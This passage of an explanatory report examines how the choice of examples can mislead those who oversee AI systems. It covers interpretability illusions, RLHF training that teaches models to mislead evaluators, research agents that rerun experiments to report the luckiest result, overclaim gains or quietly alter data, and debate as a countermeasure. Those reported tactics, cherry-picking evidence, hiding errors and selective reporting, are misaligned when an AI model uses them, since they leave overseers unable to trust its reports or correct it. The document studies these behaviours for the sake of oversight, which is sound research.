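Labels can affect many individual requests, though, even when their average effect is near zero. With the second set of near-copies, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approvals on 11 requests and lowered them on 20. A claimant with one of those 31 requests could have got a different answer because of how somebody decided another case.

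Accurate precedents also made the large models worse at matching human judgement. Yao and colleagues had three people agree on answers to some of the requests, using only the written policy, and compared the models' decisions with those answers on 39 requests. Sol matched the human answer 94.9% of the time when it saw no past cases. When the models saw three retrieved cases with correct labels, Sol's agreement fell by 15 points and Opus's by 20. Opus's agreement was 12 points higher with the labels reversed than with the correct ones. The human answers could be disputed, since the policy didn't directly settle most of these requests, but there is no sign here that accurate precedents made Opus or Sol better judges.

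Resistance to one kind of material doesn't carry over to another either. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the steadiest overseers in the restaurant experiment. The most detailed record raised its wrongful rejections from 26% to 37%, but the increase did not form a reliable trend. In the workplace decisions, the same model moved by about 40 points in either direction, while Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model, hardly responded to the failure stories. An insurer that tested its AI reviewer with one kind of material could easily misjudge how it would respond to the other.

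A misleading selection of examples would also look different for each model. To get DeepSeek to approve a wrongful refusal, a system would show it strong claims that the insurer had refused. The insurer's decisions in the examples affect Opus 5.5 much less, so strong claims that the insurer had rightly paid should work about as well, because the new claim would look weak beside them. An auditor checking those examples for bias against patients would find three correct decisions, all in the patients' favour.

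## Can the examples used to explain a model's internals mislead?

An auditor who doesn't trust the cases on the nurse's screen could look inside the model instead, but would still depend on someone's choice of examples, because researchers mostly use examples to work out what the parts of a model do.

A neural network consists of many small units, and each produces a number, called its activation, for every input. To interpret a unit, researchers run a large collection of inputs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and read the top ten or so. If all ten mention music, they label it a music unit. They read only the top inputs because nobody can read thousands for every unit, and because it seems reasonable to expect the pattern to be clearest where the activation is highest.

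### How ten strong examples can mislead

Suppose a unit in the insurer's model activates on 10,000 sentences from old claims, all of which mention a delay. In 300 of them, the patient is waiting for a knee operation. The other 9,700 are about other delays, such as late paperwork or postponed appointments. The unit's activation averages 6 on the knee sentences and 3 on the others, and within each group it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

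About 20 knee sentences will then have activations above 7.5, while there is about a 3% chance that even one of the other 9,700 will. The ten sentences that activate the unit most strongly are therefore almost certain to be about knee operations, although only 3% of all the sentences that activate it are. Ten sentences drawn at random from the 10,000 would include no knee sentence about 74% of the time.

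A researcher who read the top ten would probably label the unit "knee operations". An auditor checking whether late paperwork influenced refusals would then ignore this unit, even though it responds to late paperwork.

### The dataset illusion

The top ten examples also depend on which collection of inputs the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through Google's language model BERT. In the dataset from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what songs meant. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. In online novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

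Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns were probably real. However, they often didn't carry over to other datasets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

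Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of examples that most activated a random mixture of neurons. A clear theme in a neuron's top ten examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a special role in the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each dataset covers a narrow slice of language. BERT also represents similar sentences in similar ways, so when one sentence is at the top of the list, others like it tend to be there too. Finally, some people see patterns very readily. One annotator averaged 1.6 patterns per set, while another averaged 0.56.

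The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared 56 times. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of the questions.

Some of BERT's neurons had a more stable meaning. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within any one dataset, this happened for roughly a quarter of the word-neuron pairs. It happened in the same direction in all four datasets for only 1.6% of pairs, though that is still far more than expected by chance.

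Newer and larger models than BERT raise a similar problem. Researchers can now download ready-made labels for the internals of many models. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) warns that these labels come from a different distribution of data, such as a large and opaque part of the internet, and are likely to be worse on a researcher's own texts. An insurer's auditor who used them might be relying on examples that include no insurance claims.

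### How well people can predict a unit's response

One way to test whether examples explain a unit is to ask people to predict how it will respond to something new. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this with a network that classifies photographs, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. People saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

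People were right 92% of the time with real photographs as examples and 82% of the time with synthetic images, which software had generated to maximize activation. With no examples, they were right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. In a second experiment, people who saw just one strongly activating photograph were right 73% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw nine of the most strongly activating photographs and nine of the least. Experts in this kind of network did no better than other people.

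These results show that strong examples are informative. But the two new photographs also came from opposite extremes, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best people could do.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the test harder. Across nine image models, people were right about 80% of the time when the new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least. For two of the models, the researchers then replaced the strongest photograph with one from the 99th percentile, which activated the unit more than 99% of photographs did, and made the weak one less extreme too. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the examples stayed the same, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

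The test would be unfair if each unit responded to one thing at the very top of its activation range and something else below. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the activations tapered off smoothly with no separate peak at the top. But a smooth taper doesn't rule this out. The invented knee unit would show one too, since 300 knee sentences are too few to make a visible peak beside 9,700 others.

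### Adding cases that the examples represent badly

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, propose showing people prototypes (typical cases) together with "criticisms", which are cases the prototypes represent badly.

Their method adds prototypes one at a time. Each new prototype should resemble the data as a whole without repeating the prototypes already chosen. The method then gives every remaining case *x* a score:

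f(x) = average similarity of *x* to all the data − average similarity of *x* to the prototypes

A large positive score means cases like *x* are common in the data but rare among the prototypes, and a large negative score means the opposite. The criticisms are the cases with the largest scores in either direction, with a bonus for choosing criticisms that differ from one another.

Suppose the researcher used the ten knee sentences as prototypes. Suppose also, for simplicity, that two sentences have a similarity of 1 if both are about knees or both are about other delays, and 0 otherwise. A sentence about late paperwork would score 0.97 − 0 = 0.97, and a knee sentence would score 0.03 − 1 = −0.97. The method would therefore show the researcher a sentence about late paperwork, which would probably rule out the label "knee operations".

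Kim and colleagues tried the method in a small pilot study, in which people had to assign a new photograph to one of six groups of animals. Jitkrittum (2017), whose reading-group slides include the results, objects that the study had only three or four participants.

| Examples shown for each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
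| A random sample of the same size | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Each participant answered 18 scored questions across the four displays, so the benefit of adding criticisms could reflect a difference of only two or three answers. The larger gap between prototypes and random images is a bit more convincing. If it holds up, showing an overseer every case isn't a good substitute for choosing examples well, since people who saw all the images did no better than people who saw a small random sample.

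The method was also built to summarise a dataset. Poché and colleagues note that researchers usually select prototypes without using the model. To explain a unit, researchers would have to apply the method to the inputs that activate it.

### When a language model writes the label

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now usually study "features" instead. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. There can be millions of features, too many for people to review, so a language model reads each feature's examples and writes a label. The same or another model then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active.

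*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the 40 short passages a model sees when it labels a feature. In one test of the labels, a model judged whether marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The median score was 0.73 for labels based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly, 0.76 for a random sample of activating passages, and 0.77 for equal numbers of passages from different levels of activation. Random labels scored 0.51.

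The average gain is small, but the gain varies widely between features. For one feature, the model wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things when given the strongest examples. When given examples from across the range, it wrote a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader label was 93% accurate at identifying which passages activated the feature, compared with 74% for the narrower one. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better, producing a label about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate. A random sample produced a vague description of prepositions and possession that was 54% accurate.

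Labels based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages but more often missed passages that activated the feature weakly. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest passages would not reveal this. For example, a tester using the label "knee operations" would classify nearly every sentence correctly if the test contained the 50 strongest sentences and 50 inactive ones. If the 50 activating sentences were drawn at random instead, the label would fit only one or two of them, and overall accuracy would be about 52%.

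Explaining a unit requires examples that don't activate it, because a label such as "text about insurance" would fit every sentence that activates the unit and thousands that don't. Randomly chosen inactive examples can be too easy to tell apart from active ones, though. A sentence about the price of medicine won't show that the unit stays inactive for knee operations that go ahead on time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder inactive passages, in which a similar feature is active. It takes the labelling and testing passages from separate articles and has two language models test each other's labels.

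Methods for choosing the labelling examples still vary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range, which should help with features like the buffer and the leftovers. *DECODE* (2026) takes five from each quarter but adds no extra strongest examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows the labelling model documents that don't activate the feature, then tests whether the label can predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) still writes labels from the strongest examples alone, and tests each label on five texts that activate the feature and five random ones.

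Sampling more widely doesn't always matter much. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found only a marginal difference between using examples from the strongest tenth of activations and using examples from across the range. Both sets of labelling examples also included inactive cases, which may already have discouraged overly broad labels.

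### The luck of the draw

Even a fair sampling rule can give different results each time it runs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean every feature kept its score, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

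When only the random draw of examples changed, the value ranged from about zero to 0.35, depending on the model and the test. When only the wording of the label changed, it was between 0.65 and 0.93 on three of the four tests. On those three tests, the draw of examples therefore mattered much more than the wording of the label.

On the same three tests, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another draw about as much as chance would predict. Average scores across all features stayed fairly steady, so a paper that reported only averages would not reveal the problem. Changing the collection of texts also reshuffled the scores. This could be because some features respond only to certain material, such as computer code, but it happened even between two collections of general web text.

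van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model and one layer from each of two language models, so other set-ups may be more stable. They also tested whether scores repeat, which is different from whether the labels are right. Still, a high score from a single draw is weak evidence for any particular label. They recommend repeating the test with new draws, and reporting the texts searched, the sampling method and the number of draws.

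### When the explaining AI also picks the examples

In most of these procedures, ordinary code picks the examples and the language model reads them. Anyone with the code and the data can rerun the selection, change the rule and check whether the label still holds.

Some tests give the language model more control. In the "clarity" test in *Circuit Insights* (2025), a model writes new texts to fit the label, and researchers check whether those texts activate the feature more than ordinary ones do. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that this kind of test favours labels that are slightly too narrow, while tests that use known activating examples favour labels that are slightly too broad. Given the label "knee operations", the model might write about patients waiting for surgery and never about late paperwork. Every sentence would then activate the unit strongly, and the label could do very well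 on the clarity test.

Paulo and colleagues also describe AI agents that run repeated experiments to find the best interpretation of a unit in an image model. Choosing its own inputs could help such an agent catch mistakes. After reading the ten knee sentences, it could try one about a knee operation that went ahead on time, find that the unit stayed inactive, and look for another explanation. But it could also try ten more sentences about patients waiting for knee surgery, get a strong activation every time, and report that all 20 examples supported its label. An AI with a reason to hide what a unit does could choose inputs like these deliberately.

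The auditor couldn't tell from the 20 examples which kind of search the agent had made. A list of every input the agent had tried would help by showing whether it had looked for exceptions. A test on sentences that ordinary code had drawn from the insurer's claims would also help, because most of the activating sentences would have nothing to do with knees.

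## Do AI systems pick favourable evidence, and why would they?

An overseer can end up seeing a flattering set of examples in three ways. One is built-in selection, which doesn't require the system to have any aim. For example, the software behind the nurse's screen searches only among refused claims.

A system can also learn to pick favourable evidence out of habit. Suppose the insurer asks nurses to rate the system's reports and then trains it on their ratings. If reports that cite three matching claims get better ratings than reports that also cite one that doesn't match, the system will gradually cite fewer claims that don't match, even without modelling what the nurses are thinking.

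Choosing examples deliberately takes more capability, because the system would have to predict how a particular overseer will react to each one. If one nurse reviewing an insurance claim looks first at the patient's age and another at the surgeon's notes, the system would show them different past claims to support the same refusal.

The nurse's screen could look the same in all three cases, but an investigator could tell the cases apart. Built-in selection should stop when somebody replaces the selection code. A learned habit should be stronger after training than before it, and deliberate selection should change depending on who is judging.

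### Why training can reward omission

Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) completes seven of ten steps. If it reports all ten, it looks 70% successful. If it reports only the seven successes and the overseer takes them for the whole job, it looks 100% successful. A better agent that completed nine steps and reported all ten would look 90% successful, so the overseer would prefer the worse agent.

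Developers train many language models on ratings like these, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict which output they prefer. Training then makes the main model more likely to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what the model did. Let *s* be everything that happened, G(s) its true value and *o* the part the person saw. The person has some belief about which histories could lie behind *o* and how likely each one is. The apparent value of what happened is then:

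G_obs(s) = the average of G over those histories, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is

Training on the person's comparisons raises the average of G_obs, even when that lowers the average of G. Lang and colleagues call the difference an overestimation error when G_obs is higher than G and an underestimation error when it is lower. The agent that reported only its successes had a G of 70% and a G_obs of 100%, so its overestimation error was 30 points.

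"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if what the overseer sees is determined entirely by what happened, any inferior behaviour that training settles on must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means looking better by increasing how much the overseer overestimates the behaviour. Overjustification means doing the task less well in order to make a better impression. For example, an agent might complete nine steps but leave a log so terse that the overseer credits it with only six. If it completed eight and spent the remaining time on a clearer log, it might get credit for all eight, and so a higher rating for less work.

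In their main example, an agent gets an error when it tries to install graphics software. It can leave the error message on the screen or discard it. A person who sees no error can't tell whether the agent hid one or never touched the system. If the person assumes there was no error, training teaches the agent to hide errors. The agent might first hide one by chance, and the better rating would make it more likely to hide errors again.

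The problem disappears if the overseer knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly. If an agent that always hides its failures showed this overseer seven successes, the overseer would count the other three steps against it, much like the sceptical buyers in the disclosure models. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Many of Enke's participants ignored numbers they knew were missing, which suggests one reason it is unrealistic.

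Developers could also correct for what people can't see, if they knew what people believed about the hidden part. Lang and colleagues show that this correction sometimes recovers people's real preferences, but in other cases several sets of preferences fit the feedback equally well.

### Approval before and after training

The mathematics shows that training can reward omission, but not how readily a real model learns to omit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by having people check the same models' work before and after RLHF.

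In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words), far more than most people can read in that time, so the evidence quoted in the argument mattered a great deal. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

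Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model. One learned from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. The researchers didn't tell the models to mislead anyone, and the prompts contained no such instruction.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
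|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. Wen and colleagues compared approval of wrong outputs only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval can't come from a change in which problems it failed.

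The evaluators' comments suggest that the question-answering models had learned to defend wrong answers by cherry-picking or inventing evidence, keeping false arguments consistent, and including subtle errors about cause and effect. Cherry-picking was only one of these tactics, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it contributed to the 24-point rise. A model that quoted only genuine sentences might have persuaded fewer people.

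In the programming task, by contrast, the evaluators chose the examples. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human checking. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. Letting the overseer pick the examples gave little protection, because training had already rewarded the model for passing the kind of test people tend to write.

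This is the most direct evidence that the habit is learned, since the tendency grew with training. But the study dates from 2024 and used 45 evaluators and models with about seven billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The rates may be very different for today's systems.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal state. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt, but it did no better than chance on the models trained with ordinary RLHF. A developer who looked only for signs of planned deception could therefore miss a habit that misleads people just as effectively.

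### Selection built into research systems

Much of the later evidence comes from AI systems that do research, because they leave detailed records of what they tried and what they reported. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a project from idea to finished paper.

Machine learning researchers normally set some data aside as a test set and use it once, to measure a finished method. If they try many methods on it and report the best, part of the apparent success will be luck. Both systems use a scoring step to decide which experiments to pursue or report, and that step has access to the test results.

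Luo and colleagues gave the scoring step five versions of a project, ranked by their results during development. At first, the versions with the best development results also had the best test results. The researchers then reversed the test results, so the strongest version in development had the lowest test score and the weakest had the highest. A scoring step that ignored test results would have kept making the same choices.

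| System | Chose the strongest version in development, before and after the reversal | Chose the weakest version, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, 43.5% | 1%, 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82%, 31.5% | 0%, 49% |

This is built-in selection. The scoring step is meant to pick the most promising experiment and has access to the test results, so it would favour lucky results even if no model in the system had an incentive to produce a better paper. Readers of the paper would see only the experiment it picked.

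The AI Scientist v2 also seemed to prefer easy datasets. Luo and colleagues asked it to choose four of 20 made-up datasets for its experiments. It took 18% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it wasn't shown the best existing score on each dataset, and 47% when it was. This looks like picking favourable comparisons, but the reason is less clear. An easy dataset makes a method's accuracy look high, though its high existing score makes an improvement harder to claim. The system also chose before running anything, so it can't have been responding to its own results.

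Other choices had little to do with how favourable the results were. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, although the order was random. When Luo and colleagues offered it two equally valid measures of accuracy, with one particular measure listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs. In half of those runs, they had arranged the data so that the other measure would be higher. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the more favourable measure.

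Luo and colleagues did find undisclosed changes to the data. In one test, they corrupted enough labels to cap honest accuracy at about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported at least 97% accuracy in four of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't say so. They blame the system's internal feedback, which seems to favour quick ways to get a high score.

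Evidence can also become one-sided before a system has any results to report. "Deep research" agents search for documents over several rounds and then write a report with citations. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early document can influence the next search, which documents the agent opens and when it stops. An agent that happens to start with a study showing no benefit from extra physiotherapy might search for more like it and stop before finding any that show a benefit. Its report could then be one-sided even if every citation were accurate.

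Xiao and colleagues gave two openly available models 200 medical questions, each with a fixed pool of about 16 studies, and let the models search for four rounds. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supported and how strongly. Listing the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones shifted the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24, about an eighth of the full range, even though the pool was the same.

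Any reader who started at the top of the list and had time for only a few studies would show some of that shift. The experimenters also chose the order, so the result doesn't show that the agents were biased towards a particular answer. It is evidence of built-in selection, in which the search ranking determines which studies the agent reads. An insurer that controlled the ranking could influence the report without changing the agent. With a record of how likely the agent had been to open each study, Xiao and colleagues could correct for 39% of the order's effect.

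### Reporting the luckiest run

In the research systems that Luo and colleagues studied, a scoring step made the selection. More recent agents manage their own experiments and decide which runs to repeat. InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe what happened when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

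When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs. This gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, so the best run made the method look better than it was. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the gain in the human researchers' paper. Owen and Bye's figure fell to 15% when they counted only the part of the method that fitted the task and allowed for its slower training, so the drop doesn't measure selective reporting alone.

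The models also left out awkward comparisons. Their write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human researchers' paper, based its method on a partial version of the paper's technique. It had searched the code it was given for the technique's name, but its write-up didn't mention the technique. A reader wouldn't have seen the most important comparison, which showed that the idea wasn't new.

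These omissions are consistent with a learned habit, though Epoch AI didn't compare the models before and after training. In the transcripts, both Fable 5 and Sol recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). But Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. A model can also know that a score is inflated without working out which results a particular reader will find convincing.

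Some reports mislead without picking evidence. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared the improvements that research agents claimed with the results in their logs, across 119 runs on tasks such as chip design and training small language models. Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

The agents manipulated the evaluation much less often than they overclaimed. A clean run scores 1, and a run with one violation, such as choosing a random starting point because it scored well, scores 0.5. On tasks that involved training language models, GPT-5.6 averaged 0.88 over 12 runs, about what nine clean runs and three with one violation each would give. An agent can therefore exaggerate without hiding much, and an overseer with the full log could check its claims. The study is evidence of careless or inflated claims more than of any of the three routes, because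 it didn't look at what the agents chose to show an overseer.

Some apparent selection may also be poor record-keeping. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined 135 papers by nine research agents on 15 open scientific problems. Only 21 had passed an AI judge's integrity check. The researchers traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

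A checker who only confirmed that a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers, so they would be a convenient way to mislead. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues found almost no outright cheating with the checks designed to catch it, and they attribute the misplaced numbers mainly to poor record-keeping. The misplaced numbers would count as favourable selection only if they looked better than the correct ones more often than not, because poor record-keeping alone should produce errors in both directions.

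### Agents that gave up their best claims

Two case studies suggest the opposite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both.

Before the runs, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agent would cherry-pick its results or try different analyses until one worked. Kirgis and colleagues checked the agents' logs and code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped those claims when the evidence went against them.

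One of the papers was about controlling the personality traits of language models. The agent planned to report that traits carried over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but abandoned that plan after an early test found no effect. After an AI reviewer rejected its draft and demanded stronger experiments, the agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent did not hide it. An agent trying to look good could have chosen a weaker rival or given it less training.

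One human reviewer wrote that one agent's results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", and in its own final review that agent called its hand-picked traits "the friendliest possible case". In a small example of picking favourable evidence, both agents' final reports also cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient AI reviewing tool as important context, although the other tools had been far more critical. But the agents weren't hiding the bad news, since they had disclosed in their reports at the original deadline that their own reviews came out as a "Weak Reject".

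Giving up a claim isn't always a sign of rigour either. The agents rejected promising ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. Some of Kirgis's collaborators argued that settling on a negative result so early was similar to gaming the task.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently in the two projects. In InnovationEval, it left its repeated runs out of the write-up. When Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of their two research questions, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The difference may come from what each task rewarded. The task in InnovationEval was to beat an existing method's score. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a publishable paper, and AI reviewers kept criticising the drafts, so dropping a weak claim was one way to satisfy them. If that explanation is right, the case studies are compatible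 with agents having learned to give reviewers what they ask for. The case studies are evidence against the idea that current agents select flattering evidence whenever they can, but two research questions are too few to show how often agents behave this well.

### Choosing examples for a particular overseer

Deliberate choice has the least direct evidence. To choose examples deliberately, a system would need to learn what a given overseer finds convincing and then use that to select them.

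Current agents can do at least some of the learning. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to please an AI judge whose scoring rules they couldn't see. An agent submits, for example, a prompt for generating text, gets the judge's scores for the results and tries again, until it has used up a fixed number of scores. The researchers then test its final version on new material.

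Agents generally improved when they could get more scores from the judge, although they didn't make full use of them. Fable 5 did best when scores were scarce, but with the largest allowance it levelled off at about the performance of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

An insurer's system could get similar feedback if it saw which refusals each nurse confirmed and which she overturned. But Girit and colleagues told their agents to work out the judge's preferences, so the results show that agents can do this but not whether they would do it without being told to. The judge was also a model with fixed rules, which may be easier to learn than a person's judgement. And the agents could write new text to suit the judge, whereas a system that selects true examples can only choose from the cases in the pool.

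The role-play in *Survive at All Costs* is still the closest evidence on whether AI systems are inclined to pick favourable examples, but the model in it never had to pick cases that would fool the reviewer.

A direct test would give a system one wrong decision to defend, a fixed pool of true cases and a description of the overseer, then change only the description. None of the studies above did this. It would be good evidence of both intent and skill if the system picked different cases for a nurse who cares about age than for one who reads the surgeon's notes, and each nurse accepted the wrong decision more often with the cases picked for her than with those picked for the other nurse. If both nurses got the same three refusals, a learned habit or the retrieval code would be the more likely explanation.

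## Does it help to let an opponent choose examples too?

A system that picks its own examples has no reason to show the ones that count against it, but an opponent might show them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The debate is zero-sum, so each side has a reason to show the judge what the other left out. In the physiotherapy case, an opponent could add the most similar claim that the insurer paid.

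The earlier example of a system with 20 past cases shows how much this could help. A good system got 19 right and a poor one 14, so either could show the overseer three successes. If an opponent may then show up to three mistakes, it can show three of the poor system's six, but only one for the good system, which made no others. Even an overseer who forgot that both sides were choosing their examples would see a clear difference.

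With 200 cases and the same success rates, the good system would make ten mistakes and the poor one 60, so the opponent could fill its three places with mistakes either way. Irving and colleagues describe a way round this kind of problem, using the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the poor system claims 190 successes when it really had 140. The opponent asks for separate counts for the first hundred cases and the second hundred. The two counts must add up to 190, so at least one of them is too high, and the opponent points to it. The system then has to give separate counts for each half of that hundred, and so on. After at most eight splits, the overseer only has to check the single case on which the two sides disagree.

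Letting an opponent choose examples too helps only if the opponent knows where the mistakes are and the overseer can judge the final case correctly. More generally, debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a particular setting.

### The pixel game

"AI Safety via Debate" tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the right digit. The other had to name a wrong digit at the start and stick to it. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total, and the judge then decided which digit fitted those pixels better. Neither player could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

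| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins if the liar can change the lie | Honest player's wins if the liar must stick to one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit mattered a great deal, because a liar that can change its answer is much harder to refute. An insurer's system would be similarly constrained if it had to give its reason for a refusal before the opponent replied.

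Irving and colleagues trained the judge on random pixels and didn't retrain it for the debates, so it treated carefully picked pixels as a random sample, which is a kind of selection neglect. The honest player still usually won. But the liar never got to choose all the pixels, so we can't tell how much harm one-sided selection would have done or how much of that harm the opponent prevented.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules didn't allow it. An opponent would have the same problem in the physiotherapy case if the nurse's software could display only refused claims.

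The players also had advantages that a real opponent would lack. Before each move, they tested 10,000 possible continuations on the judge itself, but nobody can test continuations on a copy of the nurse.

### Passages from both sides

The first experiments with people were less encouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. In one version, people had only the story. In another, they also saw up to three short passages supporting each answer, and in a third, they got a written argument for each answer as well. The writers who chose the passages and wrote the arguments earned a bonus whenever someone picked their answer.

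People were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. They were right 72% to 74% of the time when they also had the passages, and 68% to 72% of the time when they had the arguments as well. So the rival selections of evidence helped, but adding the arguments didn't. The passages may have helped partly by saving time, since clicking on one took people to its place in the story.

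Each extra passage supporting an answer also raised the share of people who chose it by about three percentage points, or four when they saw arguments too. An opponent that showed the nurse one very telling claim might therefore lose some of its advantage over a system that showed three weaker ones.

The arguments may have failed because neither side could reply to the other. Parrish and colleagues' follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and passages, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. This difference could be due to chance.

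### One adviser or two

Parrish's judges could look at the story briefly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions but didn't let the judges read the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the short quotations the debaters chose, which the software marked as genuine.

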